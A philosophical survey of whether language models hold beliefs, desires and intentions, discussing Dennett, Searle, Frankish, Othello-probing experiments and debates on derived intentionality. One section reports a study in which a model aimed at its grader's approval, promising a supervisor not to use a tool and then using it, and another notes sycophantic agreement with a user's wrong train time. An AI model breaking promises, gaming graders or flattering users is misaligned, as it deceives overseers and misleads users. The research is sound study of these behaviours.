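The weak point is the opening observation that ChatGPT answered the question. A sceptic can grant that the word "Paris" appears after the question but deny that ChatGPT performed the action of answering. Block's lookup table would print "Paris" too, and an onlooker would observe the same thing. Cappelen and Dever could say that learning about the table is the kind of strong contrary evidence they allow for. But then the observation creates only a presumption, which facts about how the machine works can defeat.

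Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend roughly this position in *Deflating Deflationism*. They borrow the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal whom we have never met but take to have a mind. They argue that it would be arbitrary to change our view merely on learning that the pen-pal was a machine. Everyday ascriptions of mind are therefore the default, and critics have to give a reason to reject them.

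One possible sign that a model lacks an ability is that it fails on slightly altered tasks. A student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has probably memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure counts against an ability only if there is no equally good explanation that is compatible with having it. For example, language models have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, so the error doesn't show that they can't count. People have blind spots too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they readily answer "two", although the ark was Noah's.

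Grzankowski and colleagues apply their default to knowledge, beliefs and desires, and urge more caution about conscious experience. The default shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't help much in deciding which desire to attribute, because an ordinary user might say "it was trying to comfort her", "it was trying to keep her talking" or "it was trying to write what raters like".

### The chat game

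In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) gives language models the benefit of the doubt by adopting Dennett's approach. He credits them with millions of beliefs and a single basic desire.

Frankish looked for beliefs by questioning ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac. It replied that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where a fan called Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author married. The replies were consistent with one another. Someone could have predicted their general drift by ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, but not by knowing only that engineers had built the program to give suitable replies. The pattern was imperfect, since on another trial ChatGPT put the wedding in Paris.

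Beliefs alone don't lead to action, and Frankish finds no basis for ascribing to a language model a wish to inform, warn or comfort anyone. Dennett's strategy is to ascribe the desires a system ought to have, given its needs. A language model has no needs, because it doesn't sustain itself, reproduce or depend on company. A chess computer has none either, and the simplest motive to ascribe to it is a desire to play chess. Frankish proposes that a language model likewise wants to play the "chat game", in which a player must give informative, truthful, relevant and clear responses to text from an unknown source. Users can adjust the rules by asking for fiction or verse. On this account, the chatbot made a move in the game that reassured the woman, but it wasn't trying to reassure her.

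Frankish concedes that the same single desire might account for people if we looked only at their words. But a friend who says "you'll be fine" may also lend the woman a jacket and drive her to the interview, and we need a richer set of desires to predict all this. He also considers whether a model's goal might be to predict the next word. Ascribing that goal would also require ascribing very detailed beliefs about word sequences, and would do no better than the design stance.

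Frankish's argument from needs is open to question. Dennett's chess computer has no needs, yet Dennett substitutes the programmers' purpose for them and says that the computer wants to win. If developers train a chatbot on ratings, and raters reward comfort, comforting people may be something the chatbot ought to want in the same sense. Frankish instead treats the ratings as practice at the chat game. The two accounts can lead to different predictions. Suppose the woman writes that she has not prepared at all and has nine hours left. A player bound by truthfulness should tell her to start reading about the company, whereas a system that aims to calm her should tell her not to worry. Frankish's account also depends on language models only talking. An agent that refunds a late parcel shows some of the non-verbal behaviour that he thinks justifies ascribing more desires to people.

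Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, attribute beliefs and desires to a character that the network plays. In their example of twenty questions, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A human player would have had one object in mind throughout, but the network had not settled on one, and random sampling selected among the objects still possible when it generated the reply.

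Here the intentional stance correctly predicts that the answers will be consistent, but wrongly predicts that the object will stay the same on a second try. "It was thinking of a teapot" is at best true of the character in one finished transcript. The example has less force for models that write hidden working before they reply, since they can write "teapot" at the start and refer back to it.

### Representations inside the network

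Goldstein and Levinstein take the opposite approach to Cappelen and Dever. They collect conditions from existing theories of mental representation and check each against research on how language models work internally. They look for representations in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, rather than in its fixed weights.

| Condition on a representation | Evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein cite |
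|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | Researchers can read places and dates off the activations of Llama 2 models |
| It affects behaviour | Changing a stored plural to a singular should make "apple" likelier than "apples" after "I ate these", and such edits have worked |
| It takes part in recognisable reasoning | A network learning a type of addition first memorised answers, then switched to a general method |
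| Its structure mirrors what it represents | Models trained only on text place colour words in an arrangement resembling human judgments of similarity |
| Some selection process produced it | Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors |

Their main case study is an experiment with Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on an 8×8 grid and flip any opposing discs they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3", and the model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal moves from 93.29% to 0.01%.

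The model might have memorised the games. To check, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on test games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

They then tested whether the network's activations encode the state of the board. They trained probes, small separate classifiers that use only those activations to label each square black, white or empty. The best probe mislabeled about 1.7% of squares. The same type of probe mislabeled about 26% when applied to an untrained network, so the information came mostly from the network's training. Simpler, linear probes always mislabeled at least 20%.

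A probe can pick up information that the network itself doesn't use. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one square had changed, for instance from white to black. The network's predictions then suited the altered board. Errors, meaning legal moves it missed or illegal moves it included, averaged 0.12 per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

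Goldstein and Levinstein think the overall case for representations is strong, but they also report findings that complicate it. Other researchers think the Othello model uses thousands of special-case rules to get from the board to a move, and tests on city maps have found incoherent internal representations of the streets.

We can infer little about what the Othello model wants from its legal moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out that the model was trained on moves chosen at random from the valid ones, whereas the program AlphaZero learned to win. Suppose there are ten legal moves and one is clearly the best. An opponent who assumes that the model wants to win will expect that move, but if the model draws moves from its predictions, it will play that move only about one time in ten. All she can predict is that the model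 will name a legal move. The network has a state that tracks the board but no aim that the state serves, so an interpretationist has little reason to call the state a belief.

Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games, and it is less clear whether the intentional stance fits this one. When they measured which squares influenced a predicted move, the version trained on random games relied almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal. The championship version relied on many others, as a strategic choice would. Ascribing a wish to win might well help to predict its moves. However, the network may only be continuing the games of human experts who wanted to win, which it can't do well without picking up the effects of that wish on their moves. One could test this by giving the network the first half of a game in which Black has played badly on purpose.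 If it keeps playing badly for Black, it is continuing a transcript, but if Black's play recovers, "it wants to win" is the better description.

### Games, plans and side effects

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action much less conclusive. Some of it comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In experiments by Mei and colleagues, the GPT-3 version of ChatGPT made more generous offers if it had already played the responder. The GPT-4 version did not, but it was willing to accept a smaller share as responder if it had already played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests an ability to use game theory with other agents in mind. The shifts could also be a simpler effect of the earlier round, which stays in the text that the network is continuing. Choosing between these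 explanations requires knowing whether the shifts serve a goal, such as earning more money. This is harder to determine because the two models shifted in different circumstances.

Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, write and test code across several files, and try another approach when a test fails. An observer can predict much of this by attributing to the agent a desire to meet the user's specification, beliefs about the state of the code, and a current plan. It is useful to predict that the agent will try another approach, even when nobody can predict which one.

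There is also evidence of planning within a single reply. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the intermediate steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse. Activity corresponding to possible rhyme words appeared before the model began the line that would end in one of them. After a line ending in "grab it", for example, "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the line leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. So a network can produce one word at a time and still choose earlier words to suit a later one. This resembles how intentions guide the choice of means in Bratman's theory, though the plan covers only about a line of verse. An outside observer could predict the rhyme equally well from the design stance, since the network learned from rhyming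 poems.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024) formally define intention in a way that distinguishes intended outcomes from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if bringing it about is part of the reason for its choice, so that some other choice would have been at least as good if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. Suppose a shop's agent values a calm customer at 10 and the effort of writing an email at −1. Writing yields 9 and not writing yields 0, so it writes. If the customer were going to be calm anyway, writing would yield 9 and not writing 10, so it would not write. The agent therefore intends to calm the customer. The email also takes up space on a server, but the agent would still write it if that space were certain to fill up anyway, so filling the space is a side effect. The definition also gives the expected result for Anscombe's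 man at the pump, who does not intend the household's deaths because he would pump for his wages even if they were certain to die anyway.

To apply this test to the chatbot, suppose the woman adds that she already feels calm. If the reply no longer reassures her, the goal of calming her passes the test. But people also stop reassuring friends who say they are calm, so a network that had only learned how people write would make the same change. A convincing experiment needs a case in which the goal and the learned pattern lead to different behaviour.

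### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, comes close to providing one. During training, an automated grader scores a model's work. The researchers wanted to know whether models learn to aim at the grader's approval instead of what users or developers want. The two aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs so that each aim would lead to different behaviour.

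The researchers used another language model to write thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers, and trained two copies of the same model on different sets of them. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these roles. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI system behaved, so that neither copy could imitate an example. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keep its word or break it to complete a coding task. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training.

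| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late version, but only about doubled them for the early version.

The pattern also appeared with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four stages of training and 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two of these other parties, the results changed comparatively little over training, so the late version had not simply become more suggestible. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b,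 an open model that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led it to cheat on software tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. In the same comparison with another model, Kimi K2.5, the shifts were only 15 and 2 points.

This difference would have been hard to predict from the design stance, because the designers did not want a model that breaks promises and the actual grader was the same for both copies. An observer who ascribes to the late version a desire for high marks and a false belief about how to get them predicts it straight away. A critic can reply that the fictional documents are part of the design, and that training on text about a grader will naturally affect what a network writes. But the documents contained as much about the leadership as about the grader, so the critic still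 has to explain why the grader mattered more, and why it mattered more later in training. Engineers may eventually find a mechanism that stores what the grader rewards and steers the output accordingly, but their account of it would describe the same belief and desire in other words, much like the "folk-cognitivist" explanations that Larghi and Datteri discuss.

This is better evidence for goals than an ordinary chatbot's replies, but the trend over time comes from a single training run, the tasks were mostly short, and the increase was weaker on some of them. The extra training may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The method also cannot show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

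One transcript bears on intentions in particular. In it, the late version wrote that the unit tests would decide its mark and that it would promise never to use the tool and then use it, which it did. Unlike the chatbot's explanation of why it had comforted the woman, which came after the reply, this statement came before the act and matched it. Højmark and colleagues warn that such written reasoning often doesn't correspond neatly to what a model does next, so they compared behaviour across many runs instead.

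### Answers that shift with the wording

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as different ways of pursuing one goal. How much this weakens the case for beliefs and desires depends on what is supposed to have the goal.

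The case for applying the intentional stance is weakest for the trained network because, as Chalmers argues, its behaviour varies too much between contexts. It can still have a few dispositions that hold across many settings, such as the late o3 version's tendency to follow the grader.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might instead be a separate agent. A session playing chess would want to win and have no interest in a poem that another session wrote yesterday. Differences between sessions would then be no more puzzling than differences between two people. But if every change in behaviour counts as a change of agent, nothing could count against any claim about what an agent wants, just as nothing counts against the claim that a lectern wants to stay put. The reply therefore works only if each session shows some stability of its own.

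Flattery can make it hard to attribute a stable belief to a chatbot within a single session. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a man that his train leaves at 9:40. He says he thought it was 10:15, and the chatbot apologises and agrees with him. This is very poor evidence that the chatbot has a belief about the train, but quite good evidence that it wants to please him. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the shifting answers, and that the chatbot may be saying things it does not believe.

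Ideally, one would test this by checking whether the network still represents the departure time as 9:40 while it writes 10:15. Some researchers say they have found internal markers of truth and falsity, but others, including Levinstein, think their studies are flawed. The supposed goal also has to rule out some replies. If every reply counts as an attempt to please, even a refusal that makes the user angry, the goal can't be used to predict anything. In the coding experiments, moreover, the models tended to satisfy the grader's wishes rather than the user's.

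For a character such as the Assistant, a change in output is evidence against a trait like kindness only if the character itself changes, for example if rewording a request turned it from helpful to spiteful. Writing a bully's dialogue for a novelist is no more evidence against the Assistant's kindness than writing a villain's lines is against an author's.

Agents built around a network can be steadier than the network alone. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents whose programs store beliefs, desires, plans and observations in files, and feed them back to the network when it chooses what to do. In one example, each agent plans its day in detail from its memories of the day before. This weakens one of Goldstein and Levinstein's doubts, that agents start each session from scratch. Another doubt is that an agent's goals come from the user's instructions, but many of an employee's goals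 come from a manager's instructions, and we still say that the employee intends to finish the report. Their remaining doubt is harder to answer. Pre-training, later training, the operator's instructions and the user's request may all push an agent toward different goals, with no clear order of priority. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence on how memory, tools and the ability to act affect such questions.

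### Picture generators

The intentional stance is much less useful for predicting what a text-to-image model will do. Suppose the prompt is "A harbour at dusk". From the intentional stance, we would say that the model believes the user wants a picture of a harbour at dusk and desires to provide one, so it will produce one. We would make the same prediction from the design stance, because the model is designed to turn captions into matching pictures.

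Orseau and colleagues compare how well an agent description and a device description predict a system's behaviour. Suppose both descriptions of an image model give a probability of 0.95 that its picture will contain a harbour. Each harbour that appears then multiplies the odds in favour of an agent by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so an observer who starts at even odds is still at even odds after a thousand pictures.

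The intentional stance does not help predict the threatening sky either. The weather changes with the seed, so any desire for menace would have to appear and disappear with the starting noise. Someone who does not know the seed can predict only how often such skies appear, whichever stance she takes. If the prompt had been "a threatening sky over a harbour", one could predict the menace, but from the user's intention rather than the model's.

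When the intentional stance and the design stance lead to different predictions, the design stance can be more accurate. Many older image models tended to draw an elephant when given a prompt such as "a room with no elephant in it". We would expect this from a system that matches words to visual features, but not from one that understood the request and wanted to satisfy it.

An image generator might still have rich internal representations. But even if a probe could read off the distance of every boat in the harbour, that information would serve no goal, like the Othello model's internal representation of the board. A diffusion model does work towards a finished picture over dozens of steps, but it follows a fixed schedule and does not start again if the boats come out with three masts instead of two.

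Developers can add that ability by connecting the generator to a language model that writes the prompt, inspects the result and requests another picture if the masts are wrong. "It wants two masts" then helps us predict that the system will keep trying after a failure and stop after a success. The goal belongs to the whole system and would remain if the developers replaced the picture generator with a different one.

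## Original and derived intentionality

John Searle, a philosopher of mind and language, thought that computers have only derived intentionality, and no record of successful prediction would have persuaded him that their states are really about anything. He thought they were like an encyclopedia, which is about Peru only because people wrote it and can read it. A reader's thought about Peru seems to have original, or intrinsic, intentionality, because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

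Suppose engineers load the encyclopedia into a computer that answers typed questions. Users may feel they are talking to someone, but on this view the answers still have meaning only because people use the program to find things out. A chatbot looks like a more elaborate tool of the same kind. Searle argued that this holds however elaborate the program is.

### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this.

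Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which shapes to send out in response to which shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English.

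The argument runs as follows:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form, whatever they mean.
2. Someone can follow any such rules without understanding the symbols, as the man in the room does.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding or for original intentionality.
4. People have original intentionality because of what their brains physically do.
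5. So anything else that has it must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and a program alone cannot provide them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's argument to the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics. Searle thought that an artificial brain with the right causal powers could think, and he left open whether it would need our chemistry. But he would presumably have regarded the internal representations that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss as further symbols that mean something only to the researchers.

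Many critics reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. It doesn't quite follow that the system wouldn't understand Chinese either. One computer can simulate another, and the simulated computer can crash while its host keeps running, so a process can have properties that the person carrying it out lacks. Searle can respond that this possibility gives us no positive reason to think that anything in the room understands. The only reason is the quality of the answers, and he was asking whether good answers are enough.

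The example therefore casts doubt on whether good answers prove understanding, but it doesn't prove that a program cannot produce understanding. Our intuitions about a man with a rulebook may also be a poor guide to programs as large as today's. To run Llama 3 70B by hand, he would have to do roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token, which would take over 4,000 years at one per second.

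Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that the man in the Chinese room would receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera and that his output moved the robot's legs. If Searle was right, training a language model on pictures as well as text would not give it original intentionality either.

### Dennett's vending machine

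In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) argues that people don't have original intentionality, whereas defenders of AI usually try to show that a computer could have it.

His main example is the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine, which he calls a "two-bitser" ("two bits" is slang for a quarter). A quarter puts the device into a state, Q, in which it accepts the coin, and so does the right sort of metal slug. We call accepting the slug a mistake only because the device's makers and owners want it to detect quarters. Nothing inside the device makes it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector.

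Someone then ships the device to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, Q now means that someone has inserted a quarter-balboa, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, even though the mechanism hasn't changed. If the device reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing.

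Dennett's opponents could accept all this about a vending machine, so he extends the argument to people with a story. In it, you arrange to sleep in a capsule until 2401 so that you can see the 25th century, and you build a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, foresee dangers and bargain with other robots. It makes its own plans, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon you. If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, then the robot's intentionality is only derived. But natural selection has shaped people as what the biologist Richard Dawkins called survival machines for their genes, so Dennett concludes that our intentionality is derived in the same way as the robot's.

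One difficulty is that a robot's intentionality can derive from its designer's thoughts, but genes and natural selection have no thoughts. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. But it can still favour a design for one reason rather than another. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they beat rhythmically. Dennett thinks that such reasons determine, as far as anything does, what a brain state is for and therefore when it is in error.

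Searle can reply that evolution explains how brains got their powers but isn't the source of what thoughts mean. Similarly, a vineyard's history explains why its wine contains alcohol, but the alcohol, not the history, makes people drunk. Searle's objection was about programs, so the robot story is a bigger problem for those who deny that machines have original intentionality on the grounds that someone designed them.

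On Searle's view, a machine's behaviour could not establish that it has original intentionality, even if it behaved like a person for a lifetime. Dennett has to deny that there is always a fact about what a person means, as he did in the case of Ella and her two rival interpreters. He imagines moving a man called Jones to a planet where "schmorses" look like horses. Jones sees one and thinks "horse". He could be mistaken, or his thought could now be about schmorses. Believers in original intentionality hold that his thought has a definite meaning, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett also has to deny that people have special authority over what their own thoughts mean. This is hard to accept, because the woman with the interview seems to know without any evidence that her worry is about it.

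Fred Dretske suggested as a compromise that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning but could not have it when first built. This might apply to language models, which get most of their abilities from training. Jerry Fodor objected that any line between learning a meaning and having learned it would be arbitrary. Developers stop training a model at a definite moment, but they may choose that moment for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as cost or a release date.

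### Johnson's triad

The owners of a coin detector can easily give it meaning because they know what they want it to do. It is less clear what meaning people give to a system whose output they can't predict. The ethicist Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), denies that computers are moral agents. She argues that they have no mental states, and that even if they did, they would lack "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom. But she thinks computers have another kind of intentionality, and therefore belong to the moral world in a way that natural objects do not.

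Redaelli's account combines the intentionality of the designer, the user and the system. The designer's is built into the system, and the user's input activates it. The system's share is its function, its capacity to turn inputs into outputs even if no programmer specified the output for each input. In the interview case, the developers wanted to make a helpful chatbot, the woman wanted an answer to her worry, and the system tends to turn messages like hers into soothing replies. This tendency is neither aboutness nor an intention to act, so calling it "intentionality" makes the system's contribution sound more like the woman's and the developers' than it is.

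Johnson also argues that a system that learns still does so in the way people programmed it to learn. If its designers and users can't foresee what it will do, they are engaging in risky behaviour. Suppose a publisher prints a generated harbour scene in a children's book without looking at it, and there is a corpse in the water. On Johnson's view, the publisher and the developers took a risk, and we don't need to ask what the image model meant.

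The philosopher David Gunkel objects that this is a more complicated version of the old view that machines are mere tools, and that it still treats human beings as the only legitimate moral agents. But a view can be human-centred and correct, so Gunkel needs to show that it leaves something out. It does leave out an account of the system's behaviour. If a man recklessly lets a dangerous dog off its lead, we can hold him responsible for the bite without knowing whether the dog meant to bite. Johnson's argument about risk likewise concerns responsibility, so she needs her separate claim about mental states to rule out intentions in the machine. Redaelli finds Gunkel's charge too sweeping, but he denies that "risky behaviour" covers cases where designers want surprising results. He proposes the term "preter-intentionality" for these cases.

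### Whether the outputs mean anything

If a chatbot's intentionality is derived, its sentences have meaning, as an encyclopedia's do. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a language model's sentences have no meaning, because words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and language models lack these intentions.

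Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, even though her words have a true reading that her listeners would naturally choose. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about.

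They then extend the point to all words. Any string of marks could mean endlessly many things across possible languages, so something must connect a particular use to one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about a car in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. This intention need not be conscious. It is enough that a thought about a flying mammal leads Sita to say "bat".

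Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a language model plays this role. Tokens often aren't meaningful units, and "bat" has the same encoding for the animal and the sports equipment. The same type of network can learn from protein data or brain scans, and they think it cannot register that its numbers stand for words. Sita chooses between ways of expressing one thought, whereas a model samples from tokens that may lead to sentences with quite different meanings.

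The claim about "bat" is true only of the network's first step. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that after self-attention the network represents "bank" differently for rivers and for finance. Researchers have also found that such networks encode which expressions refer to the same thing. A state that distinguishes the two kinds of bat can therefore help produce the output. The claim about sampling fits the toy case where a random draw decided between "fine" and "late", but not a model running at a temperature close to zero.

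Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that people could interpret the network's numbers in many ways. But one could say the same of the activity in Sita's brain, so they need to explain what gives her states a definite meaning.

Grindrod doubts that language models have meaningful mental states but rejects the claim that their words need intentions behind them to have meaning. He thinks we should apply theories of how words, rather than thoughts, get their meaning. People may have needed intentions to set up a convention, but that doesn't mean every later speaker needs an intention to follow it.

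One such theory comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who explained names as shared practices. Producers have dealt with the thing named and can add information about it, while consumers rely on the information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of all the names they use, and that consumers still use names meaningfully. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, mainly because some names are ambiguous. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later conversation could settle what a word referred to. For example, if a chatbot mentions a bat and its next sentence is "It is flapping its wings", then "bat" referred to an animal.

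Grindrod also applies Ruth Millikan's theory that a word has meaning because of its history. People keep reproducing the word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. An ant that happens to trace "bat" in the sand does not continue that history, but Grindrod argues that a language model does, because its training makes it sensitive to the reasons people had for using the word.

If a chatbot writes "A bat is stuck in the window" with no context, there may be no fact about whether "bat" means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. That would make this sentence ambiguous, but it wouldn't follow that all of the chatbot's sentences are meaningless. To establish that, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to show that a word can't be used according to a convention without an intention. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet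 aardvark is not using it for the emperor. This shows that an intention to use a name differently can break the link with earlier uses, but not that the link also breaks when there is no intention.

A chatbot's words might also get their meaning from its designers' intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names* gives the example of a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. Their bank sends automatic messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, but each message refers to one of them, because of the details he gave the bank and the purpose of the system. Similarly, when a thermostat displays "The temperature is 70.3 F", that sentence can be true. On this view, a chatbot's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers.

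This is a better explanation of why the output counts as language than of what a particular word refers to. The bank's records determine which Samuel a message is for, but no developer has thought about the bat in the window. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) raise another problem in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians*. Suppose one team builds a model to measure the probabilities of sentences, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. If both models print the same words, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words meant anything.

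### Libraries and invented names

Lederman and Mahowald start from copying instead. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody meant to copy it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view bibliotechnism. Its obvious difficulty is that language models write sentences nobody has written before.

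To show how a new sentence could inherit its meaning, Lederman and Mahowald consider some simpler programs. One copies single words at random from existing texts. Each word has meaning, but if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be a fluke, like words the wind had formed in sand. Another program takes that sentence and replaces the name with one from another text. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

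A sentence can be grammatical but unintelligible, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models preserve intelligibility, in that they write intelligible text because their training text was intelligible, and would write gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If English* texts also had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. But English* texts are as intelligible to their readers as English texts are to us, so the example changes the text's meaning but not its intelligibility. It does show that the weights alone can't determine what a model's words mean, just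 as the mechanism of Dennett's coin detector can't determine whether it detects quarters or balboas.

Lederman and Mahowald think invented names are a more serious problem for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name and state facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether someone's intentions could have given the name its reference.

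| Possible source of the reference | Lederman and Mahowald's objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated replies during training | Models without this training could probably do the task too |
| The model's creators | The same model built for another purpose would produce equally meaningful text |
| The user who wrote the prompt | The name would still refer if a random process had happened to produce the prompt |
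| The reader | Words formed by the wind are just as readable, but have no meaning |

They consider the reader the most promising option for bibliotechnism. But they think it is simpler to suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and this supposition also predicts how the model will answer further questions about Starlight. If interpretationism is true, the supposition's simplicity and predictive success are direct evidence that the model has intentions, so anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become somewhat more confident that the model has them.

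"Marion Starlight" may instead be short for "the person who did all this", a description whose words all have inherited meanings. To test this, a user could stop the model after it has mentioned only the Committee and the execution, and ask many times who Starlight is. Saint-Just and Couthon also served on the Committee and were guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. If the model sometimes names one of them, it had not settled on a person, just as the chatbot playing twenty questions had not settled on an object. If it always names Robespierre, the result is inconclusive, because he is the most famous of the three. A model that writes hidden notes could settle on "Robespierre" before inventing the name "Marion Starlight", but the invented name could then inherit its reference from "Robespierre".

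Lederman and Mahowald's other example avoids this problem. A model makes a new picture out of keyboard characters, invents names for parts of it and uses those names to describe it. The parts have no older names that the new ones could stand in for. A defender of bibliotechnism could say that the model has picked up the general human practice of introducing names, much as a thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought of because it follows a general rule. But the model would then pass on a way of creating new references as well as the references in its training text, and a library cannot use such a practice by itself.

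### Answerability as a test

*Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models* (Tortoreto, 2026) proposes a category between words on a page and human thought. Language models have derived intentionality because they operate through meanings they do not own, which Tortoreto calls semantic parasitism. This intentionality is "dynamic" because the models produce new text to suit the context, unlike the symbols on a map. Tortoreto thinks the missing element is the standing of someone whom others can hold answerable for her commitments, rather than consciousness or a biological brain.

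Tortoreto compares language models with people's implicit beliefs to isolate why people have original intentionality and models do not. Both are distributed, opaque and acquired from statistical patterns, so none of these features can explain the difference. But people are answerable for their implicit beliefs. On Tortoreto's account, training on human feedback only calibrates a model to norms that belong to others. A system with a different architecture could in principle become answerable.

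Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his 9:40 train leaves at 10:15, and he misses it. If a friend had told him this, he could ask for her reasons, expect her to make amends and trust her less in future. The chatbot can write an apology, but it may give the next traveller the same wrong time, and the man would have to complain to the company. A chatbot is therefore not answerable for its assertions and promises in the way a friend is.

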